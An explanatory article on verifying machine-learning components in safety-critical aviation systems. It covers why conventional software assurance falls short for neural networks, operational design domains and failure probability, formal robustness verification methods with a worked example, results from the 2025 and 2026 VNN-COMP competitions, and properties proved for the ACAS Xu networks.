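# Verifying machine-learning components with formal methods, large-scale testing, adversarial testing and service experience

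## What must be verified in a machine-learning component, and why is ordinary software verification not enough?

A machine-learning (ML) component of a product such as an aircraft, car or train gets its behaviour from training on examples, whereas a programmer writes the behaviour of ordinary software as instructions. Before either kind is used in a safety-critical role, its makers must verify it, which means showing that it meets its stated requirements. Aviation has verified ordinary software for decades under detailed standards, with a very good record. Neural networks, the trained models behind most camera-based functions, fit those standards badly. Engineers have four other sources of evidence: mathematical proof, testing on very large numbers of inputs, deliberate searches for failures, and the record of a product in real use.

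A runway-sign detector is a convenient example because engineers have published several worked versions of one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an emergency braking system that helps keep a taxiing aircraft out of areas marked by No Entry signs. Software prepares images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft, and a neural network checks each image for a sign. A confirmation step accepts the sign as real only if the network found it in enough of 12 images. A controller then alerts the crew or activates the brakes.

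The model is the network alone, a mathematical function that turns an image into an answer. The ML component is the model plus the image preparation, the confirmation step, and the software and hardware that run them. Engineers set requirements for the component as a unit, which aviation documents also call a machine learning constituent. The system is the whole braking and alerting installation. Evidence about the model alone does not establish how the component or the system will perform. The component can still confirm a sign that the network misses in several images; in Pai's calculation, the network may miss up to one sign image in ten. The component can also miss a sign completely without causing harm if the pilot sees it.

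Verification also differs from validation, which means showing that the requirements are the right ones. Pai's system works with a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 metres per second squared. On those figures the aircraft rolls about 46 metres before the pilot acts and another 20 before it stops. That leaves 19 metres, a little over a second, for the detector to do its work. If pilots really need four seconds, the margin shrinks to under four metres, and no amount of verification against the 85-metre figure would reveal the problem. (ML practitioners use the word differently. The "validation data" that Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, define are examples for tuning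 a model, and have nothing to do with validating requirements.)

### How conventional airborne software earns approval

Approval starts with a safety assessment, which lists the ways each aircraft function could fail and rates the consequences. *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the highest acceptable average probability per flight hour for each severity of failure. These limits, called safety objectives, are on the order of $10^{-3}$ for a minor failure condition, $10^{-5}$ for a major one, $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous one and $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic one, which usually means the loss of the aircraft.

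Hardware wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can measure, so they can combine the rates and compare the result with the objective. Software errors come from mistakes in development, and a program that gives a wrong output for some input will do so every time it receives that input. The standards therefore rely on development assurance, which requires more rigorous work to find and remove mistakes when the possible failure is worse. The FAA allows this because exhaustive testing of a complex system is either impossible, since nobody can determine all its states, or would take too many tests. EASA, the European regulator, states explicitly that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A.

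The levels run from A, the most demanding, to E, which carries no obligations, and depend on what the component is used for. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, assign levels to three uses of a similar sign detector. They assign D if it shows signs to a pilot who is already looking out of the window, C if it triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking, and B or A if an aircraft relies on its output to taxi by itself.

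*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) traces the chain of standards from safety assessment (ARP4761A) through system development (ARP4754B) to software (DO-178C) and complex electronic hardware (DO-254). DO-178C explains little of its own reasoning, so Holloway tried to reconstruct it in a NASA study, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. The core of that reasoning is that if the requirements contain everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe, so the standard can concentrate on correctness alone.

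To show correctness, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests execute. Level D does not require this measurement. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also produce every possible outcome of every decision. At level A, developers must also show that each condition within a decision independently affects its outcome.

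In this scheme, poor coverage reveals incomplete testing. It can also expose code that does not correspond to any requirement, since tests written from the requirements may never reach it. Such code could do something unintended in flight. When DO-178C was new, Holloway reported that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error.

None of this produces a failure probability for the software. The guidelines deliberately avoid the concept, as Pai notes, and aircraft makers have only ever verified numerical safety objectives for hardware. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, calls the result a conundrum because the goals for the aircraft are probabilities, the work on the software is all about correctness, and it is unclear how more work on correctness lowers the probability of failure. The problem predates machine learning in aircraft, but developers of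 conventional software can tolerate it because they have good reason to think that they have removed nearly all the mistakes.

### Where the scheme breaks for a neural network

The first difficulty is writing the requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a runway. No text or model can describe every way a runway may appear to a camera, given the weather, the light and the quirks of the sensor, so developers collect millions of images and use training to fill in what the description lacks. The images then serve as a specification. Dmitriev and colleagues explicitly treat their datasets as high-level software requirements. They tag each image file and link it in both directions to a written requirement, for example that the data must include signs in snow.

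That repairs one part of the trace, but the part from the images to the code stays broken. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights together, and no particular weight implements the snow requirement, so an inspector cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Vidot and colleagues conclude that traceability can no longer show that the implementation is complete.

Code coverage fails for a different reason. The program that runs a network is short and repetitive. For each layer, it multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The same lines run whether the image shows a sign or a hangar. Decision coverage is hardly any better, because the main decision in such code is whether a number is negative, and one image will produce thousands of numbers with each outcome. The stricter level A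 criterion adds nothing for that decision, because it depends on a single condition. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the aviation industry, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can yield 100% coverage.

Losing the other use of coverage, which is to find unintended functions, is probably worse. In hand-written code, an unintended function tends to have its own lines, so a gap in coverage can reveal it. In a network, the same lines and largely the same weights produce both the correct response to a No Entry sign and a mistaken response to a red-and-white advertisement, so there is no gap to find. Mislabelled or biased training data can cause such behaviour, and Vidot and colleagues see no way to rule it out with the usual activities.

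*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL, considers two substitutes for covering lines of code. The first is to cover each weight, which it argues is neither feasible nor useful because the behaviour depends on the combined effect of all the weights. The second is to divide the inputs into classes that the program treats alike and test a few from each. This works for an altitude reading, where every value below some threshold may follow one rule. It is extremely hard for a set of pixels, since two images that look the same to a person can fall on different sides of a network's decision boundary.

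Much ordinary testing still applies to machine-learning components. Developers still have to check that the code computes a ReLU correctly, that sums do not overflow, and that floating-point arithmetic is handled properly, and existing methods are suited to these checks. But those methods cannot establish that the component's answer is right, even when the code computes it correctly.

The car industry found the same gap in its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, which deals with failures of electronics and software. Delseny and colleagues recount that the need for a complementary approach became clear during the standard's revision between 2016 and 2018, because equipment can violate a safety goal even when nothing in the vehicle has failed. For example, a network can overlook a sign in fog while its code runs as written. The revision work led to a separate document, ISO PAS 21448, on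 the "safety of the intended functionality".

### Operating conditions and the probability of failure

If a component will sometimes be wrong, its requirements have to state where it must work and how often it may fail. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to operate. Dmitriev and colleagues specify their ODD through the images that their datasets must contain. The images must cover three US airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, distances of 10 to 16 metres, and ranges for the camera's height and sideways offset. Splitting the distances, heights and offsets into three bands each gives 1,296 combinations, and countless different images fit each combination. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines an ODD for a camera that finds the runway during landing. Ranges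 for six parameters define the cone in which the aircraft may be. The runway must also have distinctive markings, be completely unobstructed, and be the only one that fits the approach.

The operational design domain (ODD) must also be validated. A detector could pass every test within the 16 metres covered by *Runway Sign Classifier* and still be of no use in Pai's braking system, where an aircraft at full taxiing speed needs about 66 metres to stop once the alert sounds. This is not a fault in either design, since the two are separate.

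The ODD specifies the limits of the operating conditions but not how often each condition arises. Engineers therefore also need an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) contains a simple one for a neural runway detector. The tests cover approach angles from 1 to 7 degrees, while the profile assumes that the angle is normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 95% of approaches then fall between 2 and 4 degrees. An approach at 6 degrees or steeper has a probability of roughly one in a billion, so failing on all of them would barely lower the detector's score. The score therefore depends on extreme angles being as rare in real operations as the normal distribution implies, which they may not be.

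With a profile in hand, it becomes possible to give a failure probability to something that involves no chance at all. The networks that aviation is considering are static, meaning that their weights stay fixed after training. The same image always produces the same output, right or wrong. The chance lies in which image comes next. Pai defines the probability of failure as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

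where the sum runs over all possible inputs $x$, $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of meeting that input in operation, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the network $f$ gives a wrong answer for it and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong.

Suppose a detector reads every sign correctly except in fog at dusk, when it always fails. At an airport where one sign encounter in a thousand happens in fog at dusk, its failure probability is 0.001. At an airport where two in a hundred do, the same detector, with the same weights, has a failure probability of 0.02, which is twenty times higher. A network's failure probability is therefore always relative to a profile of operating conditions, and it means little when quoted without that profile.

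The same formula for failure probability could be written for a conventional program, but development assurance aims to leave no wrong answers in such a program, whereas everybody expects a trained network to give some. For a yes-or-no detector in which every error counts the same, Pai proves that this probability equals the generalisation error, the standard ML measure of how a model performs on inputs drawn from its operating distribution. Because the true distribution is unknown, engineers cannot calculate the probability exactly and have to estimate it from samples or put a bound on it.

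Because a trained network is deterministic, two copies of it will fail on the same image, so a second copy offers no protection. Dmitriev and colleagues instead pair two networks of different design, built by different people and trained on images from two different flight simulators.

### Four kinds of evidence

Delseny and colleagues also drew up an early systematic list of what stands in the way of verification. Their working group brought together companies such as Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. They published in March 2021 and presented the result as a snapshot of unfinished work, limited to networks that finish their training before entering service. The committee drafting aviation's ML standard has since drawn on it, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The list has seven challenges under the heading of verifiability:

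1. how to define mathematically the properties to verify;
2. how to make formal methods applicable to large networks at an acceptable cost;
3. how to design networks so that useful properties hold by construction;
4. which measures of test coverage suit ML components;
5. how to take credit for tests run in simulation;
6. how to specify and build test sets when training data drive the behaviour and the inputs have very many dimensions;
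7. when to stop testing, and whether the size of the test set should depend on the problem or on the size of the model.

"Credit" in the fifth item means verification credit, the share of a verification obligation that a regulator accepts a piece of evidence as fulfilling. How much credit a result deserves depends on what it is based on, which differs considerably among the four kinds of evidence.

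| Evidence | What it examines | What it yields | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A mathematical description of the trained network, over every input in a stated set | A theorem that a property holds throughout the set, or a counterexample | The property captures the requirement, and the deployed software computes what the description says |
| Large-scale testing | The component's outputs on very many recorded, generated or simulated inputs | An estimate of how often it fails, with a margin of error | The inputs match the operational profile, and the answers used for marking are correct |
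| Adversarial testing | Inputs or scenarios that a search selects because failure looks likely there | Specific failures, or a search that found none | The failures found could occur in operation, and the search was able to find those that matter |
| Service experience | The record of a product in real operation | A failure rate over a known amount of use | Future use and future versions resemble the past, and people notice and report failures |

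The correct answers in the testing row are hard to obtain. Testers call the source of these answers a test oracle, and a test with millions of images needs an automatic one. But a machine that could reliably check a sign detector's answers would itself be a sign detector. A simulator avoids this problem because it generates each image from a known sign position, but its images may not resemble real ones.

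Testing and service experience give failure rates, which depend on the operational profile. A proof that covers every input in a set holds however often those inputs occur, so it does not by itself give a failure rate. For example, one could prove that no small change in brightness makes the network miss the sign in a particular photograph, and still not know how often a taxiing aircraft will see anything close to that photograph.

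## How can a property of a neural network be proved?

A proof needs a precise statement. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, the statement usually has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y.$$

Since nobody can define the set of all images that contain a No Entry sign, engineers prove narrower properties. The most common is local robustness. In this case, $X$ contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ in each pixel, and $Y$ contains every output that gives the correct class the highest score.

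A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property by searching for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If it finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, the property is true for every input in $X$, including those nobody has tested.

Testing can easily miss a counterexample, even in a very small network. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. From these results, it seems to compute roughly the larger input, with an error of about 0.2 at worst. But for the inputs 100 and 0 it returns 107.9, an error of nearly 8.

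### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The property to prove is that $y$ is at most 1.5. It holds because $y$ is the distance between the two inputs, which cannot exceed 1. Nobody will spot such a shortcut in a network with millions of weights, so a verifier has to work through the layers.

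Interval arithmetic does this by tracking only the smallest and largest possible values at each step. The differences $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ each lie between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The attempt fails because this range extends beyond 1.5.

The property may still be true despite this failure. For $y$ to reach 2, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ would both have to equal 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic ignores that the two neurons depend on the same difference.

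Splitting the problem by the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ restores the lost information:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $x_2 - x_1$ is zero or negative, so $h_2 = 0$. The other neuron passes its input through unchanged, and $y = x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0 and 1.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$, and $y = x_2 - x_1$ again lies between 0 and 1.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, and $y$ never exceeds 1 in either, so two short calculations prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs.

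### Bound propagation and linear relaxation

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation, which carries a description of all possible values through the network one layer at a time. The description may include values that the network can never produce, but it must include every value that it can. As Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, this makes the method sound, because whatever holds for the larger set also holds for the real values inside it. The extra values can cause false alarms, like the range up to 2 above.

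Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose that a neuron receives a value $a$ between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive. The graph of ReLU over that range is flat up to zero and then rises, so it lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the worked example, let $a = x_1 - x_2$, with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. Then $h_1 \le (a+1)/2$. The second neuron receives $-a$, so $h_2 \le (1-a)/2$. When the verifier adds the two bounds, $a$ cancels and leaves $y \le 1$. Linear relaxation therefore proves the property without splitting.

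The relaxation cannot prove every true property. Suppose the network had a second output, $z = h_1 - h_2 - x_1 + x_2$. Checking the two cases shows that $z$ is zero for every input. But at $a = 0$ the relaxation allows $h_1$ to be as high as 0.5 while $h_2$ is 0, so the best bound it can give is $z \le 0.5$. It therefore cannot prove that $z$ stays below 0.1, though splitting on the sign of $a$ would prove this immediately.

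Tools differ in the shapes they use and the direction they work in. CORA and PyRAT, two European verifiers, use zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides that can record dependencies between neurons. CROWN, a widely used relaxation method, works backwards from the output to the inputs. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) compares the two directions. Working forwards takes about as much computation as running the network once, but it gives looser bounds and has difficulty with large images. Working backwards is more accurate, but it needs bounds on the inner neurons beforehand and scales badly when the network has many outputs. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the lower bound on each ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU curve, so the verifier can choose the slopes that give the tightest result.

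### Branch and bound, and exact encodings

Branch and bound automates the split from the worked example. The verifier first bounds the output over all of $X$ and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it divides the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing the sign of an uncertain neuron (one whose bounds allow both negative and positive values). It then bounds each part, sets aside those it has proved, and keeps dividing the rest until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

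For a ReLU network, splitting on neurons must eventually produce an answer. Once the verifier has fixed every sign, the network is a linear function on that piece, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find its exact maximum. With $n$ uncertain neurons there are at most $2^n$ pieces, which is four for the worked example and about $10^{30}$ for a network with 100 uncertain neurons. Verifying a large network is therefore practical only if the verifier can set aside large pieces early. The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, does this by using the fixed signs in the bound calculation and processing many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

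Another approach is to write the network as a set of equations and inequalities with no approximation, and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Ducoffe shows the usual encoding for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables may take only whole values. Each uncertain neuron with input $a$ and output $h$ gets a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge a,\qquad h \le u\,\delta,\qquad h \le a - l\,(1-\delta).$$

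The constraints force $h = a$ when $\delta = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. In the worked example, the solver finds that the largest possible $y$ is exactly 1. Linear relaxation is the same encoding with each switch $\delta$ allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, because the last two constraints then together give the straight-line bound from the previous section.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logic with arithmetic, treat each neuron as a choice between $a \ge 0$ with $h = a$ and $a \le 0$ with $h = 0$. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver can record a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, works this way.

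Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early solver of this kind for ReLU networks, in 2017. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks of 300 neurons each that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In that competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

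The methods differ in what their answers are worth:

| Method | Sound: are its proofs always right? | Complete: does it always reach an answer, given enough time? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for counterexamples | It gives no proofs | No |
| Bound propagation and linear relaxation | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound on neuron signs | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| MILP and SMT | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks |
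| Estimating the output range from samples | No | No |

These entries assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use, and a verifier without bugs. In practice, tools combine methods from several rows. Ducoffe describes a pipeline at Airbus that first attacks the network to find counterexamples, then tries CROWN on the inputs where the attack fails, and uses MILP only on those that CROWN cannot settle. This order cuts computing time considerably because the slow MILP step runs on few inputs.

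Some tools in the competition also report "proved" on weaker evidence. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs, and reports a proof if none of those it finds breaks the property. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique whose guarantees hold only with a certain probability. An engineer who wants to use a result as a proof must therefore know which tool and mode produced it.

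### Why some proofs take too long

Every complete method faces the same theoretical obstacle, which is that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that finds one quickly in every case could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found flaws in the earlier proofs of NP-completeness and repaired them.

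One of the competition's benchmarks, which turns logic puzzles into networks, shows why verification is difficult. Each puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 otherwise, so a network can count the broken clauses by adding up these outputs. Other neurons can penalise inputs between 0 and 1, since $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. An input with no broken clauses and no penalty exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast, complete verifier could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

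*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with just one layer and a single output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved hardness for two-layer networks with one output and every input set $X$ that has some room in all directions. It concludes that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer itself and not from an awkward choice of $X$. The problem can be harder still for quantised networks, which store numbers with few digits to save memory. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that it is PSPACE-hard for these networks when the property concerns individual bits.

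These results describe the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 of the logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each, with about 100 seconds per puzzle. The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify, and three other factors matter more.

The number of uncertain neurons determines the number of possible splits. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more uncertain neurons. This doesn't change whether the property is true, but it makes the property harder to prove. The two best tools still settled all 120 instances in 2026, while n2v, a new Python verifier, settled 33.

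When a network has few inputs, the verifier can divide the input space instead of splitting on the states of neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its instances. Halving the range of every input gives four pieces for a network with two inputs, but $2^{3072}$ for one that takes a 32-by-32 colour image.

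The size of $X$ matters because a smaller set leaves fewer neurons uncertain. In the worked example, if $x_1$ is between 0.6 and 1 and $x_2$ is between 0 and 0.4, then $x_1 - x_2$ is always positive, neither neuron is uncertain, and interval arithmetic alone gives $y$ between 0.2 and 1. Small sets can also help with much larger networks. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which contains image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, the best tools settled 99 of 100 instances. But each set covers only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a taxiing aircraft moves much further than that between consecutive images.

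### Properties built in by design

Designers can also choose a network whose structure guarantees the property before training. The simplest case is monotonicity, which means that raising a certain input never lowers the output. This holds if every weight between that input and the output is zero or positive and the activation functions never decrease. The guarantee covers all inputs and needs no verifier. Without such a restriction, training does not guarantee monotonicity. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

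A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's outputs can change. A network has Lipschitz constant $K$ if changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each output by at most $K\varepsilon$. Suppose the correct class's output exceeds the runner-up's by $m$. A change of $\varepsilon$ can lower the correct class's output by at most $K\varepsilon$ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the answer stays the same whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $m/(2K)$. Once $K$ is known, proving local robustness takes a single division for each image.

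A small enough $K$ is difficult to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value, which is $2 \times 2 = 4$ for the worked example. At the centre of the input square $y$ is 0, and no input lies more than 0.5 from the centre in either direction, so $y$ is at most $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic. The network's true constant is 2, which gives $y \le 1$ and would prove the property, but finding the true constant of a large network is a hard problem. Designers therefore constrain the weights of each layer so that the product stays small. Ducoffe describes this as limiting the model's capacity to fit noise, but it may well limit its capacity to fit useful detail too.

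Certified training lies between design and proof. During training, the developer runs bound propagation on each example and penalises the network when the worst-case bound is bad. This produces networks that are easier to verify, but it guarantees nothing by itself, so somebody still has to run a verifier afterwards. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Some of the results, which Ladner and colleagues report, were:

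| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale. Training for robustness to the larger changes reduced accuracy on unchanged images from 83.5% to 57.2%. The resulting network had fewer unresolved cases even though each input set was larger, presumably because the training led it to learn a simpler function.

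The wide network appears less robust than the standard one at 2/255, but this may be because the verifier ran out of time on some images. If all the unresolved images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A low proved score can therefore reflect either a fragile network or an unfinished verification, and one image in seven remains unresolved.

Building a property into a network therefore works very well for the few properties that a network's structure can express. Proof after training can address any property of the form "for every $x$ in $X$", but each proof covers only one network and one set $X$.

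### What the tools could prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. The organisers run every tool themselves on cloud computers of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances.

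A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether that is a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero if it runs out of time. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT got 963 answers right, but another 86 were judged wrong, so it scored zero. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

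α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814, NeuralSAT with 1,726 and NNV with 1,150. The winner settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its developers had also proposed seven of the benchmarks, alone or with others, which may have helped a little. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the organisers found no wrong answers among its results.

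SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, shows how much branch and bound contributes by leaving it out. It searches for counterexamples, tries linear relaxation, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but most of the difficulty is clearly in the proofs.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported the previous year's results under the same points system. α,β-CROWN also won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, on a smaller main track of 16 benchmarks. The table compares α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks used in both years. The organisers partly redraw the instances each year, so small differences mean little.

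| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Settled in 2026 | Settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 600 s | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | about 1,200 s | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | about 210 s | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
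| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 129 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 36 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 125 of 200 |

Verifiers had no difficulty with the largest network in the table, VGGNet-16, but left more than a third of the instances unsettled for the vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters. This is partly because some of the properties for VGGNet-16 let only a single pixel change, whereas those for the transformers let every pixel change by one brightness step. Transformers also contain more kinds of non-linear function than a ReLU network, so straight lines approximate them less well. Progress was clearest on CIFAR-100, where the share of instances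 settled rose from 65% to 80%.

The traffic-sign networks classify German road signs and use weights of only +1 or −1. In both years, the tools settled instances for these networks only by finding counterexamples and proved no robustness properties. The competition's hardest new benchmark came from Kaulen's certified training experiment, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of its 60 instances, each in about six minutes or less.

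These percentages don't estimate how many real requirements a tool could prove. Benchmark proposers choose properties of suitable difficulty. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, which makes the tools look weaker than they would on unfiltered images. The input sets are also very small compared with an operational design domain, and almost all the image properties cover only inputs close to a single image.

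A reported proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, far more than any other tool, but the organisers judged 19 of them wrong under the looser of two rules for accepting counterexamples. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the next best tool managed 123. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed, and ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks were judged wrong.

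One remedy is to test the verifiers on problems with known answers, such as the logic puzzles or networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In 2026, on a benchmark with such counterexamples, the organisers judged eight of NeuralSAT's answers wrong and one of α,β-CROWN's. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

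## Which requirements of real systems have been proved?

Engineers have proved the most about networks whose inputs are a few numbers, such as distances, angles and speeds, because they can write down which combinations of inputs matter and what the output should be. They can do neither for camera images, so proofs about networks that take images as input are much narrower.

### ACAS Xu: rules that cover whole regions

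The designers of ACAS Xu, which is meant for unmanned aircraft, computed the best turn advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That may be too large for certified avionics hardware. A set of 45 neural networks that approximate the table takes up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

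*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each property covers a whole region of possible encounters, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of test cases.

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
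| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
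| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (two properties) | 1 each | Proved |

The missing answers were due to limited computing speed, which has since improved greatly. Reluplex needed 50 hours to prove the property about distant intruders. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now presents the same property as a worked example for MATLAB users.

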